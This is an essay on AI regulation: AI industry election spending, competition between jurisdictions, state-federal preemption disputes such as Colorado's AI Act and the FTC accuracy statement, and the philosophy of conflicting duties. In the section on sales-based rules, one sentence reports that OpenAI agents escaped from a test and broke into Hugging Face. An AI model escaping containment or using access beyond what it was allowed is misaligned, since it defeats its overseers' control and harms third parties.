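Two networks with ties to the AI industry spent heavily on the congressional elections, and they disagreed over who should write the rules. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its nonprofit arm has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also supported Jay Obernolte, later the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in his June primary.

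The rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
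| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress even though Public First spent almost twice as much on that race as its opponents. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost a heavily Republican state, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

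Both networks preferred primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found $50.7 million in primary spending. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Stigler's theory predicts an organised industry facing a public that barely pays attention. In 2026 the industry was divided, and the side asking for stricter rules spent more, partly with a developer's money. The public was also paying attention. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But few of those voters will follow the drafting of an audit standard, where the developers on both sides will still have lobbyists.

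The prospect of one national rulebook made seats in Congress more valuable to both networks. If states kept final authority, donors would have to fight elections in many more places, though a state legislative seat usually costs much less to contest. State lawmaking also gave some politicians a record to campaign on. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. Other state legislators may have learned from Bores's defeat that writing such a law can attract $8 million of opposition spending when they next run for office.

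## What happens when models and harms cross borders

Even a government that resists lobbying can lose developers to a more lenient jurisdiction, and a dangerous model built elsewhere can still harm its people. Competition between governments can weaken or strengthen safety rules, depending largely on whether the rules apply to developers working in a jurisdiction or to models sold there.

### A game between two governments

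Suppose two countries have one frontier developer each. Hosting a developer is worth 5 units to a country, in jobs and taxes. Each developer operating under lax rules causes 2 units of expected harm to each country, since a pathogen or a cyberattack would cross the border. Each country's rules cover only the developers operating there, so a developer can escape strict rules by moving abroad and still sell in both countries.

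If both countries are strict, each gets 5. If both are lax, each hosts one developer but bears the harm from both, and gets 5 − 4 = 1. If only one is lax, both developers move there. The lax country gets 10 − 4 = 6, while the strict one hosts neither developer, bears the same harm and gets −4.

Each government gains by being lax, whatever the other does. Against a strict rival it gets 6 instead of 5, and against a lax one it gets 1 instead of −4. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 1, although each would have got 5 if both had been strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

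Now suppose each country applies its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. A developer then gains nothing by moving, so each country keeps its own developers. If each developer sells the same product in both countries and will not give up either market, one strict government is enough to make both developers act safely.

| Governments' choices | Rules follow the developer's location | Rules follow the sale |
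|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5 each | 5 each |
| One strict, one lax | Strict −4, lax 6 | 5 each |
| Both lax | 1 each | 1 each |

In the right-hand column, a strict government gets 5 whatever the other does. A lax one gets at most 5, and less than that if the other is lax too.

This good result depends on developers selling a single product. Suppose they sell a safe version in the strict country and a lax version in the other, which halves the harm, and that getting new features sooner is worth 3 to the lax country. Against a strict rival, a country gets 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it is lax and 5 if it is strict. Against a lax rival, it gets 5 − 4 + 3 = 4 if it is lax and 3 if it is strict. Both countries therefore choose lax rules again and get 4 each instead of 5. The dilemma returns because the lax country keeps the whole benefit of its rules while its neighbour bears half of the added harm.

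Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments overestimate what they gain from lax rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gets only a brief lead. If that is right, the payoff of 6 in the first game might really be 4, and a government facing a strict rival would do best to stay strict. But a government facing a lax rival would still get −4 by being strict and 1 by being lax. Correcting the mistake would therefore help only if each government trusted the other to stay strict, which is one reason people propose an international authority.

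Some evidence from Europe suggests downward pressure on regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* cites a 2024 expert report to the European Commission's president that called the AI Act too complex and urged reform to protect Europe's position in global competition. By March 2026 the member states planned to postpone the act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, according to The News International's *EU updates AI act, rules delay until 2027*. The EU has since agreed to the delay, as Економічна правда's *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* reports. But the Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, and the changes that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

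### Which rule prevails

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written when the AI Act was still a draft, divides a company's response to a strict rule into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a second version for other markets.

Suppose a European rule costs a developer $100 million a year to meet, and Europe brings in $500 million a year in profit before that cost. Selling the compliant version in the rest of the world would lose the developer another $60 million a year, because customers there prefer a faster model. Maintaining a separate version for them would cost $150 million a year. The developer loses $160 million with one product, $250 million with two and $500 million if it leaves Europe. It therefore sells the compliant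 version everywhere, and customers outside Europe also get a model built to the strictest rule.

If a second version cost only $20 million, the two versions would cost $120 million in total. The developer would make a separate version for each jurisdiction, and each rule would affect only the version sold there.

If the developer earned only $80 million in Europe, it would leave, because complying would cost more than that. A small country that writes its own demanding rule risks driving developers away, but it can reduce that risk by copying a large market's rule. A developer that already complies in Europe could meet an identical rule in New Zealand for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

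The most lenient rule prevails when a developer can move the regulated activity and still reach everyone. Open release has a similar effect. Once a developer in a lenient country publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. A strict country can punish businesses that use the model at home, but it can't stop a criminal abroad from using it.

### The Brussels and California effects

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying European rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which has used USB-C charging on iPhones worldwide since the iPhone 15, although only the EU required it. European privacy rules spread less completely. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans two rights from European law, to delete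 their data and to take it elsewhere. The other 42 percent did not, presumably because they found it worthwhile to treat Americans differently.

Governments can also copy one another's rules. In his work on environmental standards, the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large, rich state to others. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that such rules can spread when companies that already have to meet a strict state rule lobby for a similar national one. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" plan for Congress fits this pattern, although it would also override the state laws.

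CSIS finds four measures for frontier developers that recur in American and foreign legislation, but the state laws that passed were close to existing practice. This makes it hard to tell whether the laws changed what companies do or just codified it. A rule that requires almost no change from companies will spread easily, so its spread is little evidence of whether a more demanding rule would.

### Moving the work and keeping the customers

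Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a three-step game. First, a government restricts some conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, leave, or evade the rule through regulatory arbitrage, moving the conduct abroad while still serving customers in the country. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate the arbitrage or extend its law beyond its borders.

Google used this kind of arbitrage for its book search. It scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted the copying as fair use, and let Europeans search the results. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened outside Europe. Governments can close such gaps. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give American investigators emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data wherever they store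 it.

The AI Act closes the most obvious gap by covering any provider that sells in the EU, but Lancieri and colleagues point out a remaining gap in copyright. The act requires providers to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law covers training outside Europe. Developers therefore have a reason to train their models outside Europe.

Rules based on sales also fail to cover harm that a model does before anyone sells it, and this gap matters more for safety. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test. If a developer ran such tests in a country without rules, a law that covered only products on sale would not apply to the tests. A government could respond by making safe internal testing a condition of selling any model, but it would then be regulating conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

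According to Lancieri and colleagues, rivalry between governments over rules can end in four ways: separate local rules that coexist at modest cost, agreed common rules, one government's rules adopted everywhere, or fragmentation, in which countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost to companies. The result depends on how much governments' preferences differ and how much companies save by operating at large scale. For AI, they predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

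That prediction is more convincing for chips, data and online content than for safety frameworks. A government that wants control of its chip supply has a reason to reject foreign rules, but much less reason to object when a developer gives it the same risk report already submitted to the EU.

### Products that arrive late in Europe

Companies sometimes withhold AI products from strict markets. In June 2026 Apple said its new Siri AI features would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. This was the second such delay for Apple's AI in Europe, and it had no end date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple still planned to offer the features there on Mac computers (PhoneArena, 2026, *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union*).

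The obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Apple to open its devices to rival assistants. Apple argued that this would let hijacked assistants steal users' data, and asked for 18 months to build a safe intermediary. The Commission refused to exempt Apple for that long, and a spokesperson said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The features were still missing from EU iPhones in September, but iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* observes that strict regulation tends to delay AI features in Europe more than it keeps them out.

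Europe accounts for nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, so Apple will not leave. But a company can apply the exit condition to one feature at a time. Most Europeans will probably buy an iPhone with or without the new Siri, so withholding it costs Apple little, while opening the phone to rivals could cost a great deal. A large market therefore gives a government less influence over an optional feature than over one every phone needs, such as a charging port.

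The case also shows little about safety rules, because competition law caused the delay. A study described in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) has the same limit, because it concerns privacy law. Showing that catastrophic-risk rules drive models away would require a case in which a developer withheld a model because it had to assess or reduce such risks.

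### Rules made by other people's legislators

When the strictest state's rule prevails everywhere, that state's legislators in effect govern people who cannot vote them out. Kevin Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, considers this contrary to the American constitutional design, in which states are equal and each state's authority ends at its border. He would give the federal government sole control over the development of frontier models and let states regulate their use. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he quotes the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who hoped to keep everyone in "the city, state, country, and world safe". Frazier treats this as an admission that New York meant to regulate beyond its borders.

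The objection is fair, but it applies to lax states too, because they impose risks on outsiders just as strict states impose costs. If Ohio allows a dangerous model and someone there uses it to make a pathogen, Californians may die because of a decision by legislators they could not vote for. Congress could settle the matter for everyone, but Frazier also holds that states may not step in when Congress does nothing, which leaves outsiders with the risk.

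The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the leading case on how far a state's rules may reach. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the initial cost, which the industry estimated at 9.2 percent of farm production costs. Two farm groups sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade even when Congress has not acted.

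All nine justices rejected the groups' main argument, that the Constitution forbids almost any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. Many ordinary state laws have such effects. The groups also argued that the law failed the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this point five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority saw no substantial burden, because producers could make all their pork comply, keep California's pork separate or stop selling there.

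Justice Kavanaugh replied that the last two options were unrealistic because separating pigs by destination would be prohibitively expensive and many producers could not afford to give up a state with 13 percent of the market. Justice Gorsuch answered that this reasoning would give voters in small states more power over what their shops sell than voters in large states have. He defended California with the same principle that Frazier relies on to restrain it, the equality of the states.

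Although the pork producers lost, the decision leaves room to challenge an AI law. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits, but only four held both views. Justice Barrett was among the five, but she did not think a judge could weigh financial costs against moral objections to cruelty. A law meant to prevent billion-dollar cyberattacks would be easier to weigh because its benefits are partly financial.

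Such a challenge would probably have to rest on the *Pike* test. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws it examines discriminates against out-of-state companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their benefits within the state.

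That comparison can mislead when a rule protects the whole country. The safeguard described earlier costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million in expected harm across the United States. New York has about 6 percent of the population, so its share of the benefit is roughly $12 million. A court that counted only local benefits would weigh that $12 million against the full $50 million cost and might strike down a rule that saves the country a net $150 million a year.

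### Does a safety duty need a separate model?

Frazier argues that AI differs from pork in the cost of making two versions. Farmers can build new pens, but training one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else would be a billion-dollar undertaking. The Civitas Institute notes that one training run can take three to four months and use computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

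Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that online companies can now tell which state a user is in and adjust what that user sees, and that the Constitution does not protect a company's preference for one national product. Their argument concerns online content, which is easy to change for each user. It extends to a chatbot's settings, but a developer cannot run a different training process for each user.

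The cost of a duty depends on which part of a developer's work it changes. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for splitting a model into separate versions during design, data collection or training, and they expect this to be much more expensive than adjusting a finished model.

| Duty | What the developer changes | Cost of differing between states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, report incidents, hire an auditor | Documents and staff time | Extra filings |
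| Check users' ages or label AI output | The product's interface | Usually small |
| Refuse requests for help with weapons | Filters, or further training of a finished model | Moderate |
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | The main training run | A second training run |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | The developer's own security | Impossible to split by customer |

The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois acts belong in the first row. A developer can send each state a different report about the same model. Each state also enforces a framework that the developer itself writes. Frazier's point about cost therefore holds for rules on training but has little bearing on these three laws.

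It was more relevant to the earlier version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models. Even under that version, a developer could have added safeguards to its model, or withheld it from New York, without training a second one.

Protecting weights is different, because a thief who copies them can use the model anywhere. A developer that wants to sell in a state with strict security rules has to protect every copy of that model, including those it keeps in other states, so customers everywhere share the cost and the protection. It might be cheap to apply other safeguards against catastrophe in only some states, but doing so would defeat much of their purpose. If a developer blocked help with pathogens only for users in California, someone in Nevada could still use the model to start an epidemic that reached Los Angeles.

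## When rules conflict and when they only differ

Rules conflict only when no course of action open to a firm satisfies them all. A developer that gave California and Nevada different safeguards would waste money and leave people at risk, but it could obey both states, so their rules would differ without conflicting.

Each entry has to describe everything the firm does that bears on either rule, such as "report to both offices on the second day". The lists include expensive options and leave out only what the firm cannot do. If options could be left out for being too expensive, any two rules that were expensive to follow together would count as a conflict.

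| Relation between two rules | How the lists compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | They match, apart from an extra filing | New York and Illinois each want an incident report within 72 hours |
| Difference in strictness | Everything on one list is also on the other | One authority allows 72 hours for a report and another 15 days |
| Conflict of purpose | They share some entries, though each rule discourages what the other encourages | The ozone treaty encouraged hydrofluorocarbons, which climate policy discourages |
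| True conflict | They share nothing | One authority orders a firm to publish a fact and another forbids it |

California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline differ only in strictness, since a report within 72 hours meets both. If the police forbade any report before the sixth day, so that a suspect would not hear of the investigation, their order would conflict with New York's deadline. The developer could still meet California's by reporting between the sixth day and the fifteenth.

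An online safety law's age checks can conflict with limits on personal data, as CCIA's Matt Schruers complained, but whether they do depends on the method. If the privacy law only limits how long a company keeps identity data, the company can look at a passport, record "over 18, checked on 3 March" and delete the image. But if the safety law required the company to keep a copy of the passport for a year, and the privacy law required it to delete the copy within a day, the company could not lawfully serve that user.

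Comparing rules two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a chatbot company must check users' ages by passport, face scan or bank card. One country's safety regulator rejects bank cards because children borrow them, its privacy regulator forbids collecting passports, and another law bans face scans. Any two of these rules leave one method available, but all three together leave none, so the company would have to withdraw the chatbot there.

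### Four ways out of an apparent conflict

A firm can often comply with both rules by obeying the stricter one, as with the reporting deadlines. This works when the rules differ in degree and point in the same direction.

A firm can also offer different versions of its product in different countries. For example, a chatbot can label its output in one country and not in another. This works only if the firm can tell where its users are and each version's effects stay in the country where it is offered, so it would not work for a rule on protecting a model's weights from theft.

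A firm can follow both rules by disclosing what it does when one rule requires some conduct and the other forbids only hiding it. For example, if one law requires a company to filter a chatbot's answers and another forbids misleading customers, the company can filter the answers and tell customers that it does.

Finally, the firm can leave one market. In the earlier example, leaving Europe would cost the developer $500 million a year in profit, so a firm can be harmed even when the rules do not truly conflict. Justice Kavanaugh's objection in the California pork case was about this kind of harm, which is separate from whether a producer can obey the law. But leaving does not cancel duties that a firm has already incurred, and an American developer can hardly leave the United States.

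### The FTC chairman's letter of August 2025

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to technology companies about the European Union's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. He warned that a company could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, by censoring Americans or weakening their encryption to satisfy a foreign government.

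Most of the warning about censorship concerns actions that foreign law does not require. Ferguson worried that companies would simplify compliance by applying one policy everywhere, even when foreign requests "do not technically require that". Suppose European law requires a platform to remove a post in Germany. The platform can satisfy both governments by hiding the post from users there and leaving it up for Americans. If it deletes the post worldwide because one policy is cheaper to run, it is choosing to go further than European law requires.

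Ferguson also referred to the "expected demands" of foreign governments, which are not yet rules. He quoted a congressional committee's finding that the Digital Services Act gives companies an incentive to censor speech outside Europe. An incentive can make the lawful alternative expensive, but companies can still choose it.

Ferguson's warning about encryption comes closer to a true conflict. He cited press reports that Britain had ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted data. If the order covered only accounts in Britain, Apple could weaken encryption there and tell its customers, though Americans who exchanged messages with them would also lose some protection. If it covered Americans' accounts, Apple could not comply by changing the product only in Britain. Telling users about the change might prevent deception, but Ferguson added that weakening Americans' security to placate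 a foreign power might also be unfair, and disclosing an unfair practice does not necessarily make it lawful. If Britain also required secrecy, Apple could not disclose the change, and its only option might be to leave Britain.

Under the letter, a true conflict is therefore possible only if a foreign order covers Americans and American law forbids what the order requires. Ferguson wrote only that complying with such an order "might" be unfair. In the rest of the letter, he mainly warns companies not to extend foreign rules to Americans for convenience, and a company can heed that warning while obeying those rules abroad.

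### Colorado's AI Act and the lawsuit against it

The FTC's next warning concerned an American state, Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. He had "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The act covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. As Cahill (2026) explains in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026.

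Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026. According to Cahill, the company claimed that the act forced it to change Grok's output, regulated conduct outside Colorado, left key terms too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April and objected to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department also argued that the act in effect required developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion.

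If the act had required that, employers could not have obeyed both Colorado and federal civil rights law. But the exemption only permitted such algorithms, so a developer could have ignored it without breaking any rule.

The stronger argument in *xAI v. Weiser*, as summarised by Gibson (2026), is that fear of liability would push businesses to adjust their systems until every group got similar results. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men because it penalises career breaks. If career breaks do not predict performance, the employer can stop counting them for everyone, which narrows the gap without treating anyone differently by sex. The rules would truly conflict only if Colorado demanded equal results and the employer could achieve them only by scoring men and women differently. The act required reasonable care, which is less demanding than equal results,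 though a strict attorney general might have interpreted that standard broadly.

The four constitutional claims, which make up most of the lawsuit, concern whether Colorado had the power to pass the act. They don't require a conflict between rules, because a state can exceed its powers even with a law that is easy to obey. If xAI had won, it would have had one fewer rule to follow, whether or not that rule conflicted with any other.

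No court has decided those claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, suspended enforcement at the request of both sides, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports, though some accounts described this as a court blocking the law. Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI agreed to make that request within 28 days after the state adopted final rules under the act or any replacement.

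Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026), and the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land, 2026). It became law on 14 May (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new act drops comprehensive assessments and relies mainly on notice. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify the people affected. Developers can be held partly responsible for discrimination that other state laws prohibit, but only for uses that they intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

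The lawsuit continued after the old act was gone. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement remained suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on rules for the new act. Under the April agreement, the 28-day period for xAI's request starts only when those rules are final.

### The FTC's proposed statement on steering AI outputs

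In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The commission proposed the resulting *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July by a vote of 2 to 0.

The FTC maintains that AI companies' advertising has led customers to expect the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado as its example of a state that "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs. According to PPC Land, the FTC also says in a footnote to the statement that Colorado's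 replacement act poses "many of the same concerns" as the original.

The FTC concedes that a company may avoid deception by telling customers what its system aims for. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

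That concession settles whether the rules truly conflict. Suppose the FTC is right that Colorado makes a developer adjust its outputs. The developer then has three honest or dishonest courses open to it:

| What the developer does | Satisfies Colorado, as the FTC reads its law? | Satisfies the FTC? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the outputs alone | No | Yes |
| Adjusts them and says nothing | Yes | No |
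| Adjusts them and discloses this prominently | Yes | Yes |

The last option satisfies both rules, so they do not conflict. They would conflict only if Colorado also prohibited the disclosure, but its new act requires businesses to tell people more.

Bilal Sayyed made this argument in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), published by the policy group TechFreedom. He wrote that a company is liable for deception because its claims do not match its product, and that the law does not forbid the design itself. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, reads the proposal in much the same way in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), and points out that the FTC never says that any particular state law conflicts with its own. Ferguson may have had doubts himself, since the proposal relies on a legal theory he had earlier criticised,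 that federal law can displace a state law that merely obstructs its purposes.

The FTC's best case is therefore a conflict of purpose. As Arnold & Porter explains, the commission could argue that laws like Colorado's push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is plausible for a model that is optimized for many goals at once. But the argument depends on how well disclosure works, so the FTC would need evidence that customers remain misled after reading a disclosure.

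In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the disclosure the FTC would require is unconstitutional because it would make companies profess that they had put ideology above accuracy. They think a duty to publish facts, such as the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot, would be safer. Sayyed shares some of their concern but replies that a company can obey both laws just by describing its aims voluntarily and in its own words.

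A more practical problem is that a developer may know that some disclosure would satisfy both authorities without knowing what it has to say. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with antidiscrimination law. The uncertainty could trouble a cautious company almost as much as a conflict would, but the FTC could remove much of it by publishing sample wording.

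Other objections concern the premise that adjusting a model makes it less accurate. In comments filed on 31 July in the names of 21 attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argues that no model is neutral to begin with, since developers choose its training data and shape its behaviour. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In the hiring example, dropping a factor that does not predict performance would make the tool fairer without making it less accurate, so the employer would have nothing to disclose. Other adjustments might reduce accuracy, so the FTC would need to look at each one.

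The attorneys general also note that developers deliberately stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The FTC exempts these refusals, but Sayyed finds no basis for the exemption in deception law. An undisclosed safety filter frustrates a customer's request just as an answer adjusted for fairness does. If the FTC applied its principle evenly, a state law requiring such filters would raise the same question as Colorado's law, and disclosure would resolve it in the same way.

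The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* later reported that the commission had not adopted a final version or said when it might.

### Publish or conceal: a true conflict

So far, none of these disputes has produced two clear commands that a company cannot both obey. It is easy to invent an example, but its details show how much would have to go wrong for a company to face such a conflict.

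Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, and thousands of people in two countries have downloaded them. On 1 March the developer discovers that a short, simple prompt removes the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A patch will take until 31 March.

The first country requires developers to publish a full description of any dangerous flaw within three days of finding it, so that everyone running a copy can take precautions. The second forbids them to reveal the flaw to anyone in any country until a patch is ready, so that criminals don't learn of it first. Both rules are reasonable, but the first requires publication by 4 March and the second forbids it until 31 March.

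Neither rule is a stricter version of the other, so the developer cannot obey both by being more careful. Nor can it follow each rule only in the country that made it, because the second country forbids disclosure everywhere and a description published in one country would reach the other within minutes. If each country also applies its rule to any flaw discovered while a firm was doing business there, closing an office on 2 March would not release the developer from that country's rule.

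A small change in the facts would remove the conflict. If the patch took two days, the developer could release it and publish the flaw on 3 March. If the first country accepted a confidential report and the second allowed one, the developer could report the flaw to the regulators without publishing it. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, and the second country counted a shutdown as a patch, the developer could shut the model down and then publish the flaw.

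The developer could also have avoided the problem by never releasing the weights, but by 1 March that is no longer possible, and the test has to use the choices that remain. By the end of 4 March the developer will have broken either the first country's rule, by keeping the flaw secret, or the second's, by publishing it.

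## Whether a firm can be bound by rules it cannot jointly obey

A developer required by one rule to publish a flaw by 4 March and by another to keep it secret until 31 March will break one of them, but it may still meet all its duties. A well-known philosophical argument concludes that two such rules cannot both bind the same firm. If the argument is right, the developer has no duty under one of the rules, and the country that made that rule has no grounds for complaint if the developer breaks it.

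### The argument from "ought implies can"

The argument has seven steps:

1. The first country's rule binds the developer, so it ought to publish by 4 March.
2. The second country's rule binds the developer, so it ought not to publish by 4 March.
3. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
4. The developer therefore ought both to publish and not to publish by 4 March.
5. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
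6. Nobody can both publish and not publish by 4 March.
7. Steps 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be true.

Step 3 is known as the agglomeration principle, and step 5 as "ought implies can". Fives (2024) explains that the argument needs both. The developer can publish, and it can stay silent, so each duty on its own is consistent with step 5. Only the combined duty in step 4 conflicts with it, because the developer cannot do both.

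The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives another argument, based on the principle that no act can be both required and forbidden rather than on ability. Steps 1 and 2 directly contradict that principle. The philosopher E. J. Lemmon believed that dilemmas exist, but he warned that a logic of duty without this principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

People who think that both rules can bind therefore have to reject or reinterpret part of the reasoning.

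| What they change | Who supports the change | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, agglomeration | Bernard Williams | It has two duties but no duty to do both |
| Step 5, "ought implies can" | Lemmon and Roger Trigg | It can have a duty that it is unable to perform |
| The assumption that "ought" means the same in steps 1 and 2 | The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz | It has one duty under each country's law |

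The argument also assumes that both rules apply to the same decision-maker. According to the encyclopedia, a business can have obligations if it makes decisions from a central standpoint. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by setting up a subsidiary in each country if its head office still decides whether to publish.

### Dropping a duty or keeping both

Many philosophers accept the argument and conclude that the developer has only one duty. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a man who has borrowed a weapon should not return it to a friend who has lost his mind. The duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to return the weapon, so the borrower faces a conflict but no dilemma. One of the developer's duties might override the other in the same way, even if nobody can tell which.

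If the duties are equally weighty, opponents of dilemmas say that the developer need only perform one of them. This works well for a rescuer who can save either of two drowning people but not both. It also rules out some choices here, although it seems to require nothing, since the developer will either publish the flaw or not. If the developer described the flaw only to its ten largest customers on 3 March, it would break both rules, because it would have revealed the flaw without publishing it.

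In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams kept both duties and rejected agglomeration, the principle that if a person ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Many judgments do not combine this way. For example, it may be sensible to accept a job in Paris and sensible to accept one in Tokyo, but not sensible to accept both. Williams thought "ought" could behave the same way.

Agglomeration is especially doubtful when the duties come from separate governments. Neither country told the developer both to publish and not to publish, so nobody issued the impossible order in step 4. But Beirlaen argues in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that rejecting agglomeration altogether goes too far. A developer that must report an incident to California and must report it to New York surely has to do both. Beirlaen would combine duties only where "ought implies can" allows it,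 which keeps the inference that the developer must make both reports but blocks step 4.

According to PhilArchive's summary of her 1980 article, *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules can be consistent even if they sometimes produce dilemmas. Rules are consistent, on her account, if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. The two disclosure rules pass this test because a developer whose patch took two days could obey both. Each legislature may therefore have acted reasonably, and the conflict arises from the facts. Marcus also thought that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make such conflicts rare. On that view, both governments and developers should try to prevent them before a flaw appears.

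"Ought implies can" also applies less strictly to legal duties than to moral ones. A company that owes $200 billion and has $20 billion still owes the other $180 billion, although it cannot pay. The law often uses duties both to guide conduct and to decide who bears a loss.

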